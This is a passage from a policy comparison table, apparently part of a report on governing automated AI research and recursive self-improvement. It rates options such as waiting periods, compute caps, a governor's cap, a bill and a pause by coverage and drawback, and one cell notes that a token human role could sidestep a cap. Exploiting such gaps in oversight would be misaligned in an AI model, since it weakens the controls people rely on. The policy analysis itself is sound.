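| Nine-month wait before research use | Covered | Covered if the rule has no size limit | Makes ordinary research tools out of date |
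| IFP's conditional pacing | Depends on the thresholds | Depends on the thresholds | Someone still has to set the thresholds |
| Disclosure and cap on capabilities compute | Covered, mainly through the experiments it serves | Not covered if small companies are exempt | Needs detailed audits, and the cap must fall as methods improve |
| Governor's cap on recursive self-improvement | Not covered | Not covered | A token human role may be enough to avoid it |
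| Becker bill | Partly covered if the lab is one of the five | Not covered | Monthly checks, at an unknown price |
| Pause or ban on self-improving AI | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Could ban ordinary tools or almost nothing |
| Evaluation before research use | Covered | Covered if the rule has no size limit | Needs outside evaluators and agreed criteria |
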